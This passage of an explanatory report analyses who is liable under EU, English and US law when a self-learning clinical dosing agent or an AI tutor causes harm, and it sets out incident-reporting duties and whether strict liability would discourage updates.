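- Under Article 7(2)(c), a court that is deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning. According to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), makers may be liable if such a product develops unexpected harmful behaviour.
- A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control.
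- Article 4(5) defines control broadly. It includes changes that the maker authorises, and a maker that can still supply updates keeps control.

The maker of the heart-failure agent would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that the agent learned the bad lesson at the clinic, after release. The maker designed the agent to write lessons, agreed a plan that allowed them and could still update the software.

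The patient still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. If the maker withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect under Article 10. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the maker has, so it doesn't apply to logs the maker never kept. Even without those logs, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

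The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under Article 11(1)(e), the relevant knowledge includes any gained while the product remains under the maker's control. This defence would hardly cover a lesson that a test on frail patients would have exposed. The nurse's approval does not reduce what the maker owes the patient either, because Article 13(1) rules out a reduction for a third party's mistake.

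Under Article 8(2), a hospital itself becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it into service, for instance by connecting the agent to a different language model without permission. Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act (2024), changes an agent makes through learning are not a substantial modification if the provider planned them and they were assessed in the original approval. These rules determine who counts as the manufacturer, but a planned change can still be defective.

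Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that products already in use may also come under the new rules if they are substantially modified after the start date. DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* explains that continuous learning can amount to such a modification, which counts from the moment it occurs. An agent installed in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules through its own learning, even if no one installs an update.

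The time limits for suing affect how long to keep logs. A patient has three years to sue once she knows about the injury, the defect and the responsible company. Her right to sue expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not a pupil's poor algebra results. A pupil who suffered a recognised psychological injury after the tutor stopped forwarding messages might have a claim.

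Each member state must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and reported no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order companies that aren't being sued to disclose information, so a model supplier might have to reveal whether it changed its model. National laws will differ. Finland, for example, won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

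National law still governs claims that a nurse or hospital was careless. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

### English law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by a senior judge, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement isn't binding, but few cases have reached the courts, so judges will probably consult it. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with harm from AI. An AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility always falls on people or organisations.

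Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, which describes the heart-failure agent. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

The test for clinicians remains whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co note that clinicians who don't understand a tool, or don't oversee its output, risk a finding of negligence. Clinicians could also be negligent for not using AI if competent colleagues would have used it. The nurse in July approved a plausible proposal, but other nurses might testify that they would have taken the patient's pulse before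 doubling the dose of a beta-blocker.

NHS trusts have a duty to their patients that they can't pass to a supplier, so a trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer, though it can try to recover any damages from the developer afterwards. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement makes the hospital liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the underlying rule as liability for a contractor's negligence. The difference matters if a harmful lesson passed careful review and nobody was at fault.

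Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that schools may owe similar duties. A pupil would still have to prove that the tutor caused a kind of harm that the courts compensate.

Strict liability probably wouldn't help a British patient at present, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and pure software is unlikely to qualify. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes including software and AI systems. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

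The taskforce's confidence in existing law isn't widely shared. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 77 to 88% of respondents, depending on the group, called the liability framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. Both views can be right, because a court may be able to resolve any dispute even if a nurse can't predict the result.

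### Following or overriding the agent in the United States

American malpractice liability generally depends on whether a clinician met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. A nurse who gives an unusual dose because the agent recommended it therefore takes more legal risk than one who overrides the agent and keeps to accepted practice, even if the agent was right. If using the agent becomes normal practice, overriding it without a reason may become the riskier choice.

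James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), says there isn't enough case law to predict how courts will rule, and that physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards. The article also notes that users can learn a fixed system's blind spots, but a system that keeps changing may develop new ones they don't know about. For example, a clinician trained on the March version could reasonably say in July that nobody had explained the new risk.

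### Dividing responsibility for the broken hip

| Party | Case against it | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker | The agent applied a younger man's lesson to a frail woman, and the screen hid the date of the last increase | Clinic staff approved the lesson and the dose |
| The model's supplier | Its model wrote a lesson that was too general | June's version used the same model safely, and the maker chose to use it for dosing |
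| The clinic | Its pharmacist approved the lesson, and its systems delivered the pulse reading late | It followed the agreed plan, and the tests found no problem |
| The nurse | She didn't check the pulse before approving | The screen showed a normal pulse and gave no warning |

The maker and the clinic seem most responsible, because they controlled how lessons reached patients. The supplier has the strongest defence. The nurse may share some of the blame, but disciplining her alone would not change the screen that the next nurse sees.

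Responsibility is harder to assign if the maker sends this clinic's lesson to 29 others and a patient at one of them is hurt. The maker chose to distribute the lesson, so it should normally answer for the harm. The first clinic's responsibility would depend on whether it had agreed to check lessons for use elsewhere. Contracts should settle this beforehand, and their terms need to be consistent. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* warns that application developers can be caught between customers and model suppliers if their contracts with the two differ.

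### Which incidents must be reported

Reporting harm is separate from compensating people for it, and has much shorter deadlines. The table lists the main reporting duties if the agent counts as a medical device. The AI Act row describes the law as adopted in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems take effect later.

| Rules | Who reports what, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | The maker reports serious incidents to the national authority | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
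| US medical device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary to prevent substantial harm |
| The same US rules | Hospitals report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker | 10 working days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

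For medical devices, the AI Act limits its extra reporting duty to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the EU device rules already cover injuries. Those rules can also cover incidents that might have led to serious harm, so an agent's dangerous proposal may need to be reported even if a pharmacist caught it.

In the UK, clinicians can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. It already covers medical devices that use AI, but Browne Jacobson report that many clinicians don't know this.

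An incident report on a self-evolving agent should identify the exact configuration and every clinic whose agent has the same lesson, since the authority can't identify who else is at risk from the product's name alone. The maker's reporting deadline runs from when it learns of the incident, so its contract with clinics should require them to notify it the same day.

Education has partial equivalents. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results are used to guide a pupil's learning, so the algebra tutor might qualify. If it does, its maker would have to report serious harm to a child's health or a breach of anti-discrimination law. Under the GDPR, a school must also report most personal data breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Neither duty would cover the pupils who did worse in December's unaided test. The school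 could add a duty to report such results to its contract, and require the maker to warn every other school that uses the same version.

### Would strict liability discourage useful updates?

Suppose an update prevents ten hospital admissions a year and causes two. If the two injured patients each win £100,000, the maker pays £200,000 and receives nothing from the ten who stayed well. It might keep the old version, even though patients as a group would be better off with the update. It might also give up the ability to send updates, so that the product is no longer under its control.

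The maker's risk is limited in some respects. Injured patients win only if the product was defective, and an injury alone doesn't prove that. Article 7(3) also prevents a court from finding the old version defective merely because a better one followed, so a maker can release a correction without admitting fault. But the maker may be liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety while the product remains within its control.

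The objection is stronger for updates that improve an already safe enough agent. A maker faces no similar penalty for withholding such an update, but takes on a new risk of liability by releasing it. Makers can insure against that risk and add the cost to the price, but small companies may find this difficult. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) recognises the need to balance innovation against protection and considers how insurers price the risk.

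Strict liability would probably lead to fewer updates, each tested more. For the heart-failure agent, that would favour monthly batches over lessons that take effect after every case. Without strict liability, a patient harmed by a bad update would bear the loss herself if she couldn't prove that anyone was careless, even though she had no part in testing the update.
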